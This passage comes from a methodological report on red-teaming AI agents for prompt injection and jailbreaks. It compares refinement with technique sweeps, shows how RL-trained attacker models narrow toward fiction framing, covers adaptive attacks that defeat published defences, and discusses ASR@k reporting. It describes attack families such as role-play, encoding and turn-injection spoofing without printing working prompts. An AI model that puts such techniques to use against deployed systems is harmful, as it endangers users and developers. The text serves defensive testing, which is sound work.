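### Refining one attack or trying every technique

*AutoPI* contains the clearest measurement of what testers gain and lose by concentrating on an attack that already works. Damianakis and Psounis tested an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B with AgentDojo, a benchmark of 949 scenarios in which an agent encounters a planted instruction while doing a task for its user. They compared two strategies, each starting from a *seed*, a ready-made attack included in the benchmark.

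In the first strategy, a language model rewrites the seed repeatedly. After each failure, a judge reads the record of the run and diagnoses what went wrong, and the next rewrite uses the diagnosis. The second strategy tries the seed once, then writes one attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques in PIATLAS. It then refines each failed attack with up to three variants in the same style. The maximum is $1+132\times4=529$ attempts per scenario.

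| Strategy | Attempts per scenario, at most | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| Seed, then sweep | 133 | 24.4% | 26 |
| Seed, then sweep with refinement | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| Refinement of the seed | 529 | 67.0% | 20 |

Refining the seed broke far more scenarios, but 99% of its successes used at least one of the seed's own techniques. Refinement had produced all 20 of its techniques by attempt 100, and later attempts broke more scenarios but added no techniques. The sweep had reached 24 techniques by attempt 100 and 31 by the end.

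Running both strategies in full broke 70.6% of the scenarios, compared with 68.2% for seed refinement alone when it had 601 attempts. On this target, the sweep therefore mostly found other ways to break scenarios that seed refinement could also break. Finding them is still useful to a developer, because a fix for the seed's techniques may not stop the others.

Refinement works well only if the seed is good. Damianakis and Psounis reused the same seed on IPI Arena, a set of 41 scenarios released from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, and it broke none of them. With 529 attempts, refining the seed broke 12 scenarios, compared with 14 for the sweep, and covered fewer techniques. A difference of two scenarios is weak evidence that the sweep is better, but refinement no longer had the large lead it had on AgentDojo. That lead also disappeared on a more robust target, Claude Haiku 5.5. Each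 strategy broke six of 97 AgentDojo scenarios, the sweep with nine techniques and refinement with five.

The number of techniques tends to grow with the number of successes, so the researchers also compared equal samples. Among 98 successes from each strategy on AgentDojo, the sweep's attacks used 22.9 techniques on average and the refined seed's used 14.9, so sample size does not explain the sweep's greater variety. The sweep's advantage is less clear on measures that do not use PIATLAS. With one encoder, the sweep had a Vendi score of 9.7 and seed refinement had 8.0, but with a second encoder the two were about equally varied.

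The main limitation is that both strategies stop work on a scenario at the first success. Each broken scenario adds one attack to the count, so the total of 31 techniques across hundreds of scenarios does not show whether a typical scenario is vulnerable to one technique or twenty. The order of the sweep also affects which techniques get credit. Most forms of obfuscation come near the end, after other techniques have already broken the easier scenarios. Without the early stop, the sweep would have covered at least as many techniques, and possibly more. Seed refinement might also have gained some, but probably fewer, since it had found none after attempt 100.

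Testers in a staged campaign should not copy this stopping rule. If the email assistant's testers stopped trying role-play in a cell after one success, they could not estimate how often it works there. *AutoPI* also treats every scenario separately and learns only from failures, so a success in one scenario does not affect the next. Its results are good evidence about refinement and sweeping as search methods, but they do not test a campaign that shifts its budget towards the weakest areas.

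### A search that does both

In *ASPIRE*, He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) built a system that shifts its budget. It plans tests of an AI agent in eight rounds. In each round, one language model proposes up to eight tests of areas where the system has not yet found a weakness, and another proposes up to eight that repeat, repair or extend earlier tests, so the split is fixed at about half and half. A test combines a harmful consequence, a method and a place for the injected text, and each combination with at least one success counts as one vulnerability.

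| Tests proposed by | Success rate per test | Different vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The exploiting model only | 45.5% | 24 |
| The exploring model only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploration alone found more than three times as many vulnerabilities as exploitation alone, but its success rate was 5.5 percentage points lower. Testers who chose between them by success rate would have picked exploitation and missed most of the vulnerabilities that exploration found.

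The contrast is partly due to the design, because the exploiting model could only work on candidates from an analysis of the agent done before testing began, so it had little chance to find new areas. If each model kept its limit of eight tests per round, the combined system also had up to twice as many tests as either model alone, which could explain some of its lead in vulnerabilities. The rates and counts may also come from different tests. The 52.4% is an average for one of two benchmarks, while the number of agent tools that He and colleagues list alongside the 96 vulnerabilities matches the total for both.

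### Learning from near misses

Most of a first batch fails, so testers waste much of their evidence if they study only the successes. He and colleagues sort failed tests by the point at which the attack stopped, and each kind of failure calls for a different change:

| What happened | What the next test changes |
|---|---|
| The agent never read the injected text | the user's request, or where the text is |
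| The agent read the text but ignored it | the task that the user asks for |
| The agent planned the harmful action but did not take it | how the attack justifies the action |
| The agent refused repeatedly | the place of the injected text |

Their instructions favour one change at a time, so that a success shows which change mattered.

The email assistant's testers have 228 failed attempts to sort in this way. They should use part of the reserve to repeat the attempts that the assistant never read. If the assistant planned to forward a private email and then stopped to ask for confirmation, the attack came close, so its cell should get some of the targeted attempts even though no attack there succeeded. The testers need a record of the assistant's tool calls to sort the failures, since the final reply may look the same in each case.

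### Adding prompts where a pilot failed

Testers often extend a prompt set less formally, by writing more prompts like those that exposed a problem. Khandelwal began with 30 prompts, ten each for reasoning, following instructions and using tools. After a pilot, he added five more to each category, aimed at the failures he had seen, including mistakes about time and space, breaches of strict formatting rules, and tool errors such as division by zero.

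The extended set is balanced between categories but not within them, because a third of its prompts were added after the pilot suggested that the model would fail on them. If most of the prompts added to one category are about strict formatting, that category's failure rate reflects problems with formatting more than with following instructions in general. A reader who sees only the final set may miss this because the category totals are equal.

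Khandelwal's results do not show how much the additions mattered. The target was a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, and all 45 prompts led to a failure within five rewrites, so the failure rate was the same for old and new prompts. The number of rewrites needed might have differed, but the published breakdown does not separate the two groups. The table showing which rewrite finally worked is also labelled as covering 45 prompts, but its counts add up to 30.

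The email assistant's second batch has the same imbalance on purpose. With a reserve of 96 attempts and two targeted attempts in each role-play cell, role-play gets 156 of the 240 attempts and every other technique gets 12. Role-play now makes up 65% of the attempts in each language, up from an eighth, but a summary by language wouldn't show this because the attempts are still equally divided among harm types, languages and channels. The testers should therefore mark every attempt as targeted or reserve when they plan it, and report the two groups separately.

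## How trained attackers come to repeat a few techniques

So far, the email assistant's testers have chosen the technique for each attack themselves. They could instead train a language model to write the attacks, which would save work and probably produce more successes. But an attacker model rewarded only for success tends to repeat a few techniques.

### Why a reward for success narrows the attacks

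In *reinforcement learning*, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A common version is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same harmful request, a judge scores each one, and the program compares each score with the group's average. If attack $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

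$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group has 16 attacks, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If four attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure has about −0.6. If three of the successes use role-play and one uses encoded text, training reinforces role-play three times and encoded text once, and the attacker gets no extra reward for finding a second technique.

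If all 16 attacks in a group succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets the advantage to zero in these cases, so the attacker learns nothing from the group. An attacker that succeeds 16 times with one technique therefore gets no training signal to try another, and one that fails 16 times gets no signal about which attack came closest to succeeding.

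A small difference in success rates can compound over rounds of training. In a simplified model, each technique's share of the attacks in a new round equals its share of the previous round's successes. A technique that works 35% of the time, competing with others that work 21% of the time, would grow from 10% of the attacks to 59% after five rounds and 95% after ten.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft saw this kind of narrowing in AdvGRPO, their method for training an attacker and a defender together. When they trained an attacker against GPT-4.1, its success rate with a single prompt rose from 23% to 79% on requests it hadn't seen in training. But it almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

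Two methods tried to restore variety by making the attacker's choice of words less predictable. One added a bonus for unpredictability in the first five tokens, which usually set up the attack's framing. The other rebalanced each training update to keep unpredictability steady.

| Training | Attack success rate | Mean embedding distance between attacks on the same request |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 83.9% | 0.30 |
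| Bonus for unpredictability | 73.4% | 0.34 |
| Rebalanced updates | 83.8% | 0.30 |

With the bonus, the attacks used more settings, such as documentaries and training courses, but each one still presented the request as part of a harmless fictional or professional scenario. A larger bonus made the text incoherent. Making word choice more random adds new phrasings much more readily than new techniques.

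### Attack Diversity Retention

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the loss of diversity with a different defender and measured it after every update. Each of the three runs had a Qwen2.5-14B attacker and a Phi-4-mini defender, and lasted 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round. Before each of the 24 attacker updates in a run, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests from the public list AdvBench, and earned a reward only when an attack succeeded.

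After each update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests that were not in its training set. *Attack Diversity Retention* (ADR) compares the spread of these attacks with the spread of the untrained attacker's:

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Here $d_b(u)$ is the mean embedding distance between the attacks on request $b$ after $u$ updates. An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread.

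| Run | Final ADR (95% interval) | Final ADR, matched for length | Requests broken by the first attack, before and after training | Share of successes from the most common technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 | 4%, 85% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 | 0%, 58% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 | 0%, 77% | 32% |

Tava measured success against the untrained defender, so the increase shows that the attacker improved, whatever happened to the defender during training.

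Diversity rose early in runs 1 and 2 before it fell. In run 1, ADR jumped to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. In run 3, it started at 1.01 and then declined. Someone who tested only the early attackers from runs 1 and 2 would have concluded that training makes attacks more varied.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite result, with trained attackers producing more diverse attacks than the base model. Timing may be one reason for the difference. The method also differs, since one model plays both attacker and defender. The study also reports that the base model assigned very low probability to the trained attackers' texts. This suggests the attacks are new, but it doesn't show that they are diverse, because an attacker can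 repeat a single new trick.

Part of the decline in diversity in Tava's runs came from attacks getting longer. By the end, they were 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as at the start, and the encoder places long attacks closer together even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, diversity fell by about 30% instead of almost 40%. These length-matched estimates are less certain. A ratio of final to initial diversity of 1 would mean no decline, and the intervals all extend above 0.75 but stay below 1.

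The mix of successful techniques also changed. Fictional and hypothetical framings accounted for none of the untrained attackers' 20 successes, 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. Requests to put the harmful content into another format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 65% of successes to 16%.

ADR does not show how many techniques an attacker still uses after training. Runs 1 and 3 ended with the same ADR, but one technique accounted for 79% of the successes in run 1, while four techniques accounted for between 17% and 32% each in run 3. The technique labels are rough, because a program assigned each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions. Even so, testers who train an attacker should report its success coverage as well as its ADR.

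Tava's plan set a threshold of 0.75 for a clear loss of diversity, and the decision to stop came after all three runs had fallen below it at update 22, though budget also played a part. Stopping when the results look right tends to exaggerate them, so the intervals are probably too optimistic. The evaluation used only 26 requests, and one was dropped because the untrained attacker had written too few valid attacks for it. The experiment tested only one form of training, so it could not show whether the reward, the changing defender or the training settings caused the loss.

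### Where the narrowing begins

A follow-up by the same researcher, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), added one comparison in which the defender never changed and another in which the attacker had half the learning rate, which makes each update smaller.

| Training | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 updates | Attacks that succeed after 24 updates |
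|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Attacker only | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Attacker and defender, half learning rate for the attacker | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

Attackers can therefore narrow without a changing defender. In this experiment, training the defender delayed the loss of diversity but did not prevent it.

Tava then looked for the step in training where the narrowing begins. In all 72 attacker updates of the original three runs, the successful attacks were more similar to each other than the attacks as a whole were. During the first 12 updates of the new runs, an attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar earlier attack had succeeded. This advantage was about the same whether or not the defender had just changed, so the same kinds of attack kept earning reward.

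In the run that trained both models, the most common four-word opening accounted for 7% to 16% of attacks in updates 7 to 11 and 83% to 88% in the last four updates. By then the attacker rarely used other openings, even though attacks with them still succeeded 52% of the time over the last six updates, compared with 62% for attacks with the most common opening.

This evidence suggests that the reward is the cause, but Tava did not test a different reward, so this is not proof. There was also only one run of each kind. Two of the runs had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16 after two attacker updates. The length of the delay is therefore uncertain.

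The results also suggest that testers could stop training the attacker early. After eight updates in the run that trained both models, the attacker broke 24 of the 26 requests within eight attempts, and its ADR was 1.1. After sixteen more updates, it broke all 26, but its ADR had halved. The later attacker needed fewer attempts per request, but the earlier one would be more useful to testers looking for many different failures. Testers could save the attacker at several points in training and compare the versions on both success and variety.

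### Training against many defenders

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections and other ways around a model's rules. For each injection, the attacker may change only a limited part of what the defending model reads, such as a single tool result. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. The attacker earns a reward if the final attack works and follows the rules set for attacks, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task.

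In preliminary experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They also found that this was more likely when only the attacker learned, which agrees with Tava's result. They therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, including some strong against different types of attack, so that no single trick would work on all of them.

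To show the effect, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks that worked on one defender against the other eight. Some of the attacks did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender. But an attacker that learned just one technique for each defender could produce the same result, and a campaign like the email assistant's has only one target.

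The evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are strong is better than the evidence that they are varied. In scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red succeeded more often than the human participants. The researchers base their claim that its attacks are diverse on inspecting examples, and they give no measure comparable to ADR or technique coverage.

### Rewards for variety

Testers who have only one target can change the reward instead. One early approach, in *Diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model*, withholds the reward for prompts that the attacker has already found. But if this rule covers only identical prompts, the attacker can earn the reward again by slightly rewording one.

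Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven red teaming rewards attacks that differ from earlier ones in their words or embeddings. But an attacker can request the same thing in very different words. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared variety of wording with variety of topic for three trained attackers, using GPT-4o as the target.

| Attacker | Wording | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| RFT, an early reinforcement-learning method | 14.6 | 2.1 |
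| CALM, which adds a bonus for exploration | 20.9 | 1.1 |
| RedTopic, which adds a reward for new topics | 21.9 | 13.9 |

CALM had more varied wording than RFT but even less varied topics, and its example prompts repeatedly involved assassins. Trained attackers can thus earn a diversity reward by changing whatever it measures while keeping the same underlying attack, as the attackers mentioned earlier did with capitalisation. Ding and colleagues also give their attacker a separate reward for readable text, because an attacker pursuing several rewards at once may start to produce gibberish.

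RedTopic uses a safety classifier to represent the topic of each prompt and reply, then rewards the attacker for moving away from its nearest earlier examples. Its topic score is high partly because it trains on that measure. A more serious problem for testers is that an attacker can vary its topics without varying its technique. When Ding and colleagues checked the measure on existing prompts, three sets that each used one template for many topics scored between 10.9 and 15.2, while a set with many templates and many topics scored 15.7. An attacker could therefore earn almost the full reward by applying one technique to every topic.

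Testers can vary topics more directly by choosing the attack goals first. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, generate a varied set of goals before generating the attacks. The email assistant's testers do much the same when they assign a harm type to each attempt, so a reward for new topics would add little to their campaign.

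Training needs a separate reward for variety of technique. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that measures based on words or sentence embeddings may miss real differences in strategy, and that training a single attacker limits the range of attack styles. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose a reward for strategies that differ from earlier ones, but did not test it.

For the email assistant, such a reward could split the credit among successes that use the same technique. If six role-play attacks and one encoded attack worked, each role-play attack would earn one-sixth of a point and the encoded attack a full point. The attacker could exploit this reward too, by adding a few encoded words to a role-play attack, so the testers would have to rerun such attacks without the encoding.

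Diversity rewards can also destabilise training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), an extra reward for diversity sometimes increased both the variety of successful attacks and the success rate on unfamiliar goals. In other runs, training collapsed and produced a very poor attacker. Testers using such a reward should plan for several training runs.

A simpler safeguard is to tell the attacker which technique to use and give every technique the same number of attempts, as *AutoPI*'s sweep does. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest varying the attacker's instructions during training as well, though they did not try it. An attacker whose training has favored fiction may still use it when told to use another technique, so the testers still have to label the finished attacks by technique. They should also write the coverage reserve without the trained attacker, so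 that its bias toward a few techniques does not affect the whole batch.

### What a narrow attacker does to the defender

Developers often use successful attacks to train the target model, or defender, to resist them. If the attacker repeats itself, the defender has few kinds of attack to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their best defender on four public sets of attacks and compared it with AdvGame, another method that trains an attacker and a defender together. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, so lower is better.

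| Test set | Untrained defender | AdvGRPO | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 24.0% | 10.3% |

AdvGRPO improved the defender on every test set, but about a quarter of the attacks still worked on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts unlike those used in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may be the reason. The comparison with AdvGame cannot confirm this, because the two methods differ in other ways.

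*Antares-Smaug* (2026) gives more direct evidence. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of a model, each on one family of attacks, and compared them with a control. Training on one family of injected sentences lowered that family's success rate by 22.1 percentage points and the success rate of new kinds of injected sentences by 30.0 points. But it lowered the success rate of attacks based on unusual Unicode characters by only 2.2 points, so the protection hardly carried over to attacks of a different form.

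Training a model on one family of attacks can make it more vulnerable to another. The copy trained on character noise became 6.2 points worse against floods, a family it had not seen. This result was an exception, as training on one family mostly helped a little against the others or made almost no difference.

GPT-Red is a more encouraging example. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model resisted all the human-written attacks in a dataset from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, after a manual check corrected one verdict. Much of OpenAI's other evidence comes from new GPT-Red attacks, which may repeat the techniques used in the training attacks. GPT-5.6 also differs from earlier models in other ways, so its results do not show how much the variety of the attacks contributed.

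The email assistant's developer would face this problem even if people wrote every attack. If the 96 reserve attempts had the same success rates as the first batch, about 93% of the successful attacks across both batches would use role-play. The developer should limit the role-play examples in the training set and ask for more attacks using the other techniques. The testers should also keep some attacks of every kind out of training to retest the repaired assistant.

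## Testing a system against an attacker that adapts to it

Suppose the email assistant's developer trains it on the successful attacks from both batches. If the testers rerun those attacks and they all fail, the results show only that the assistant resists texts it saw in training. The testers still don't know whether it would resist someone who reads the new refusals and tries something else. To find out, they need an attacker that adapts to the assistant, and they need to know what that attacker was able to learn.

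### Four kinds of adaptation

A *scenario* is one concrete task combined with one attack goal. For example, the assistant is summarising a supplier's email, and the attacker wants it to forward a contract. An attacker can adapt within a conversation, across attempts on one scenario, across batches, or after a repair.

| When the attacker adapts | What the attacker learns from | What the result measures |
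|---|---|---|
| Within a conversation | the target's replies so far | how often a whole conversation ends in a failure |
| Across attempts on one scenario | records of earlier attempts on that scenario | how many scenarios someone can break by trying repeatedly |
| Across batches | results from many scenarios | how many failures a team can find with its total budget |
| After a repair | the old results and the repaired target's responses | whether the repair withstands someone looking for a way around it |

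An early message in a conversation can also change how the target treats a later one, which can help or hurt the attacker. Cisco (2026) found that the difference in success rates between single-turn and multi-turn tests ranged from −35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite to +55 for Gemini 3 Pro. A single-turn test is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves in a long conversation. For the email assistant, this kind of adaptation matters mainly in the user-message channel, because someone who plants text in a document usually gets no reply.

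Across separate attempts, the target starts afresh each time, and only the attacker keeps information from earlier attempts. Descriptions of experiments can leave this unclear. The benchmark in Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries* measures adaptation across attempts, although the paper calls it multi-turn. The attacker changes its approach over 15 rounds, but the defending model has no memory of earlier rounds.

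In a staged campaign, testers adapt their attacks from one batch to the next, and a lead from one scenario can guide attempts on all the others. The attack success rate doesn't estimate how often the assistant fails in ordinary use, because the testers chose where to look.

### What fixed attack sets miss

A system that resists a fixed set of attacks may be robust, or it may resist only those particular texts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to break each defence and adapted it to that defence. Their success rate was above 90% for most of the twelve.

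They used four kinds of attack. One followed gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the model's output. Another trained a language model to write attacks, and a third used a search program that repeatedly altered its most promising prompts. The fourth came from a competition with more than 500 human participants.

Two of the defences try to keep an AI agent on its user's task, one by marking the text it should trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The human participants found 265 successful attacks against one and 178 against the other. Another defence adds a system prompt that a program has optimised against known attacks, and the trained attacker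 got past it 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no difference between the types of attack that worked with and without these three defences, which had blocked certain texts but left the underlying weaknesses in place.

For these results, Nasr and colleagues assume a powerful attacker with ample computing power and, for some attacks, access to the model's internals, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. They argue that a defence that fails after a day of computing on a GPU cluster is not secure. A developer might still want such a defence to stop casual attackers, but should not describe it as robust. The researchers also warn against ranking the defences by these success rates, since they tested different defences on different benchmarks.

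*Adaptive Adversaries* compares first attempts with repeated ones, using the same scenarios, attackers and defenders. Across 21 scenarios, the attack success rate was 0–1% when only the attacker's first turn counted and 8.3–19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds.

Those two figures do not show how much of the increase came from adaptation. If an attack works 1% of the time, fifteen independent attempts have about a 14% chance of at least one success, even if the attacker learns nothing. An adaptive attacker may also use its first round to probe the target, which would make the first-turn rate unusually low. To measure the benefit of adaptation, testers need to compare the adaptive attacker with one that makes 15 attempts without seeing any results. They can do this with little effort by writing all 15 attacks in advance.

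Adaptive attackers do not always do much better than fixed attacks. In *AutoPI*, the benchmark's own fixed attack succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, and the best of four adaptive attackers succeeded in 6. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases, but not in the other eight. Testing with a fixed set of attacks can therefore overstate robustness greatly or hardly at all, and testers cannot tell which from the fixed-attack score alone.

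Very low attack success rates are hard to interpret when the attacks may have been written for earlier models. On an indirect prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Gemini 4 Argon had an attack success rate of 0.7%, and its successor, Carbon, resisted every attack, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026). *AutoPI* notes that Google replays a fixed set of attacks from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. If this benchmark uses that set, Carbon's score shows that it resists attacks written for earlier models, but not how it would fare against new ones.

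### ASR@k and what to report with it

When an attacker may keep trying, the usual measure is *ASR@k*, the share of scenarios that the attacker breaks within $k$ attempts:

$$\text{ASR@}k=\frac{\text{scenarios with at least one success in the first }k\text{ attempts}}{\text{all scenarios}}$$

ASR@k can only stay the same or rise as $k$ grows, so a figure without its $k$ means little. Testers also cannot calculate ASR@k from the success rate per attempt alone. For example, first attempts might succeed 2% of the time against each of two targets over a large set of scenarios. On target A, every attempt has a 2% chance of success in every scenario. On target B, attempts succeed half the time in 4% of the scenarios and never in the rest.

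| Attempts per scenario | ASR@k on target A | ASR@k on target B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% |
| 100 | 87% | 4% |

Target A is much more dangerous if attackers can keep trying, while target B has a few severe weaknesses that its developer could probably find and fix. An adaptive attacker complicates the calculation further because its chance of success changes between attempts.

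ASR@k may also have a ceiling below 100%, because some agents cannot complete the attacker's task even when their own user asks for it. *AutoPI* checks for this by giving the agent each injected task directly, up to 50 times. Without such a check, readers may mistake an agent's inability to do the task for resistance to attack.

Testers should state what feedback the attacker received. After each attempt, *AutoPI*'s attacker learns whether it succeeded and sees the user's request, the agent's tool calls, the tool outputs and the visible replies. It does not see the agent's hidden reasoning or system prompt, and it is not told which defences are in place. This is far more than most real attackers would see. Someone who sends a malicious email to the assistant's user may never find out whether the assistant read it, and every failed attempt could alert the user. The testers could run some scenarios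 with full records and others with only the information that a sender would have. Comparing the results would show how much the assistant's safety depends on attackers not having the full records.

An attacker's training before the test also affects how well it does. *AutoPI* compares its own untrained attacker with one called Climbing the Hill, which had trained against a series of increasingly robust targets. On Qwen3.6-35B, the trained attacker broke 87.4% of AgentDojo's scenarios within 100 attempts each, while *AutoPI*'s seed refinement broke 68.2% with up to 601. These attempt counts don't include the work the trained attacker did before the test.

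Training on the test scenarios is a more serious problem. PIMiner is an attacker that builds a library of strategies in advance, and it used 20 of the 41 scenarios in the IPI Arena benchmark to do so. It broke 16 of the 41, compared with 14 for *AutoPI*'s sweep of techniques, but on the 21 scenarios it had not used, it broke 9 and the sweep broke 10.

An attacker can also reuse attacks that worked on other systems. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about a large human competition, reports that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer, depending on the model. If the email assistant's testers start with attacks that broke another company's assistant, they should say so, because their first attempt then builds on someone else's earlier attempts.

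Attempts also differ in how much work they take. PIMiner writes about ten thousand tokens and uses about 14 GPU-seconds per attempt, while *AutoPI* uses about 0.6 GPU-seconds. Testers should therefore report, along with $k$, the compute used by automated attackers and the hours worked by human ones.

### Why adaptation does not replace coverage

A good enough adaptive attacker would find the target's weakest point by itself, whatever technique that required. Real attackers fall well short of this. *AutoPI* cites an example from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. An older model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, withstood an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of a set of tool-use scenarios, but in only 36% of them when the attacker was limited to one technique, turn injection. Turn injection is a form of structural spoofing, the PIATLAS class of attacks that disguise where a text comes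 from.

The restricted attacker broke 64% of the scenarios, while the unrestricted one, which could also use turn injection, broke 40%. The unrestricted attacker therefore missed a working attack in at least 24% of the scenarios.

The definitions in *AutoPI* make the problem precise. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which the target survives the best possible attacker using only techniques from class $c$. If testers try only the classes in a set $S$, out of all classes $C$, the lowest survival rate they can find is

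$$\min_{c\in S}R_c\ \ge\ \min_{c\in C}R_c$$

The left side is an overestimate unless $S$ includes the weakest class. An ideal attacker with no restrictions would reduce survival to the right side or lower. Gemini 3.8 Flash's survival was 60% against the general attacker and 36% under turn injection alone, so the general attacker was far from ideal.

These figures come from one model and one technique, and *AutoPI* gives them second-hand. If the restricted attacker had more than 150 attempts, part of the difference could be due to its larger budget. The figures also describe a model that Google has since improved on. In a passage about prompt injection, thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the safety report's claim that Argon significantly outperforms Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests. But the lesson for test design does not depend on the exact numbers. An adaptive attacker tends to pursue whatever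 looked promising early, and one trained on successes may have lost much of the variety in its attacks before the test begins.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. Similar averages can also hide different weaknesses. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had overall attack success rates of 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. The 945 published transcripts work out to 15 per defender in each scenario, so those two rates represent about nine successes and one, but the models' confidence intervals still do not overlap.

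The email assistant's testers have to divide their attempts between adaptation and coverage. A reserve of 96 gives each technique 12 attempts, each in a different cell. Giving each technique six adaptive attempts in each of two scenarios would also take 96 attempts but cover only 16 cells. The testers should keep the reserve as planned and take the adaptive attempts from the other 144. They could choose one scenario for each of the eight techniques and give an attacker ten attempts using only that technique, which would take 80 attempts and leave 64 for following up role-play. One scenario is too few to rank the techniques, but ten adaptive attempts may reveal a weakness that scattered single attempts missed.

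### What a fall after repair can mean

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds weaknesses, repairs them and tests again. The system targets a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, together with a *reward model*, which scores the language model's replies during training. If the language model gives a harmful reply and the reward model scores it highly, further training will make the problem worse.

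ARES builds each attack from four components: a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. It begins by choosing components evenly. After a successful attack, it raises the weight $w$ of the components responsible, so that it will choose them more often:

$$w'=\min\!\left(w\left[1+0.2\,\frac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5}+0.2\,\min\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{rm}}}{40},1\right)\right],\ 0.15\right)$$

Here $s_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's harm rating, from 0 to 5, and $s_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score. One success can raise a weight by at most 40%, and the cap of 0.15 keeps any component from dominating. ARES also raises the weight of the component's category, on the assumption that related components will work too. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

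In the first round, ARES found vulnerabilities at a rate of 63.5%. Liang and colleagues used the results to train the reward model and then the language model. When they attacked the repaired system, the rate was 4.3%.

This fall could mean that the repair removed most of the weaknesses, or that the attacker was still searching where the old ones had been. In the second case, the fall can be misleading. Suppose an attacker uses role-play in 90% of its attempts on the email assistant and encoded text in the other 10%. A repair makes role-play much less effective but leaves encoded text as effective as before.

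| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play success rate | 30% | 2% |
| Encoded-text success rate | 10% | 10% |
| Overall, with 90% role-play | 28% | 2.8% |
| Overall, with equal shares | 20% | 6% |

The attacker's success rate falls to a tenth of what it was, but an attacker who switches to encoded text will succeed as often as before.

ARES provides some independent evidence that the repair was real. The share of safe replies rose from 75% to 95% on HarmBench and from 79% to 97% on StrongREJECT, two outside collections of harmful requests. Aiming attacks at weaknesses improved the repair. When Liang and colleagues trained on attacks made from evenly chosen components instead, the shares after repair were 88% and 91%.

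But the outside collections are fixed, and both rounds of red-teaming drew on ARES's own list of components. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only single-turn text, may miss rare, long-context or multimodal failures, and is not designed to stop attacks that append optimised strings of characters. The results are evidence of a substantial repair against the kinds of attack ARES can write, but they do not show that a new kind of attack would succeed only 4.3% of the time.

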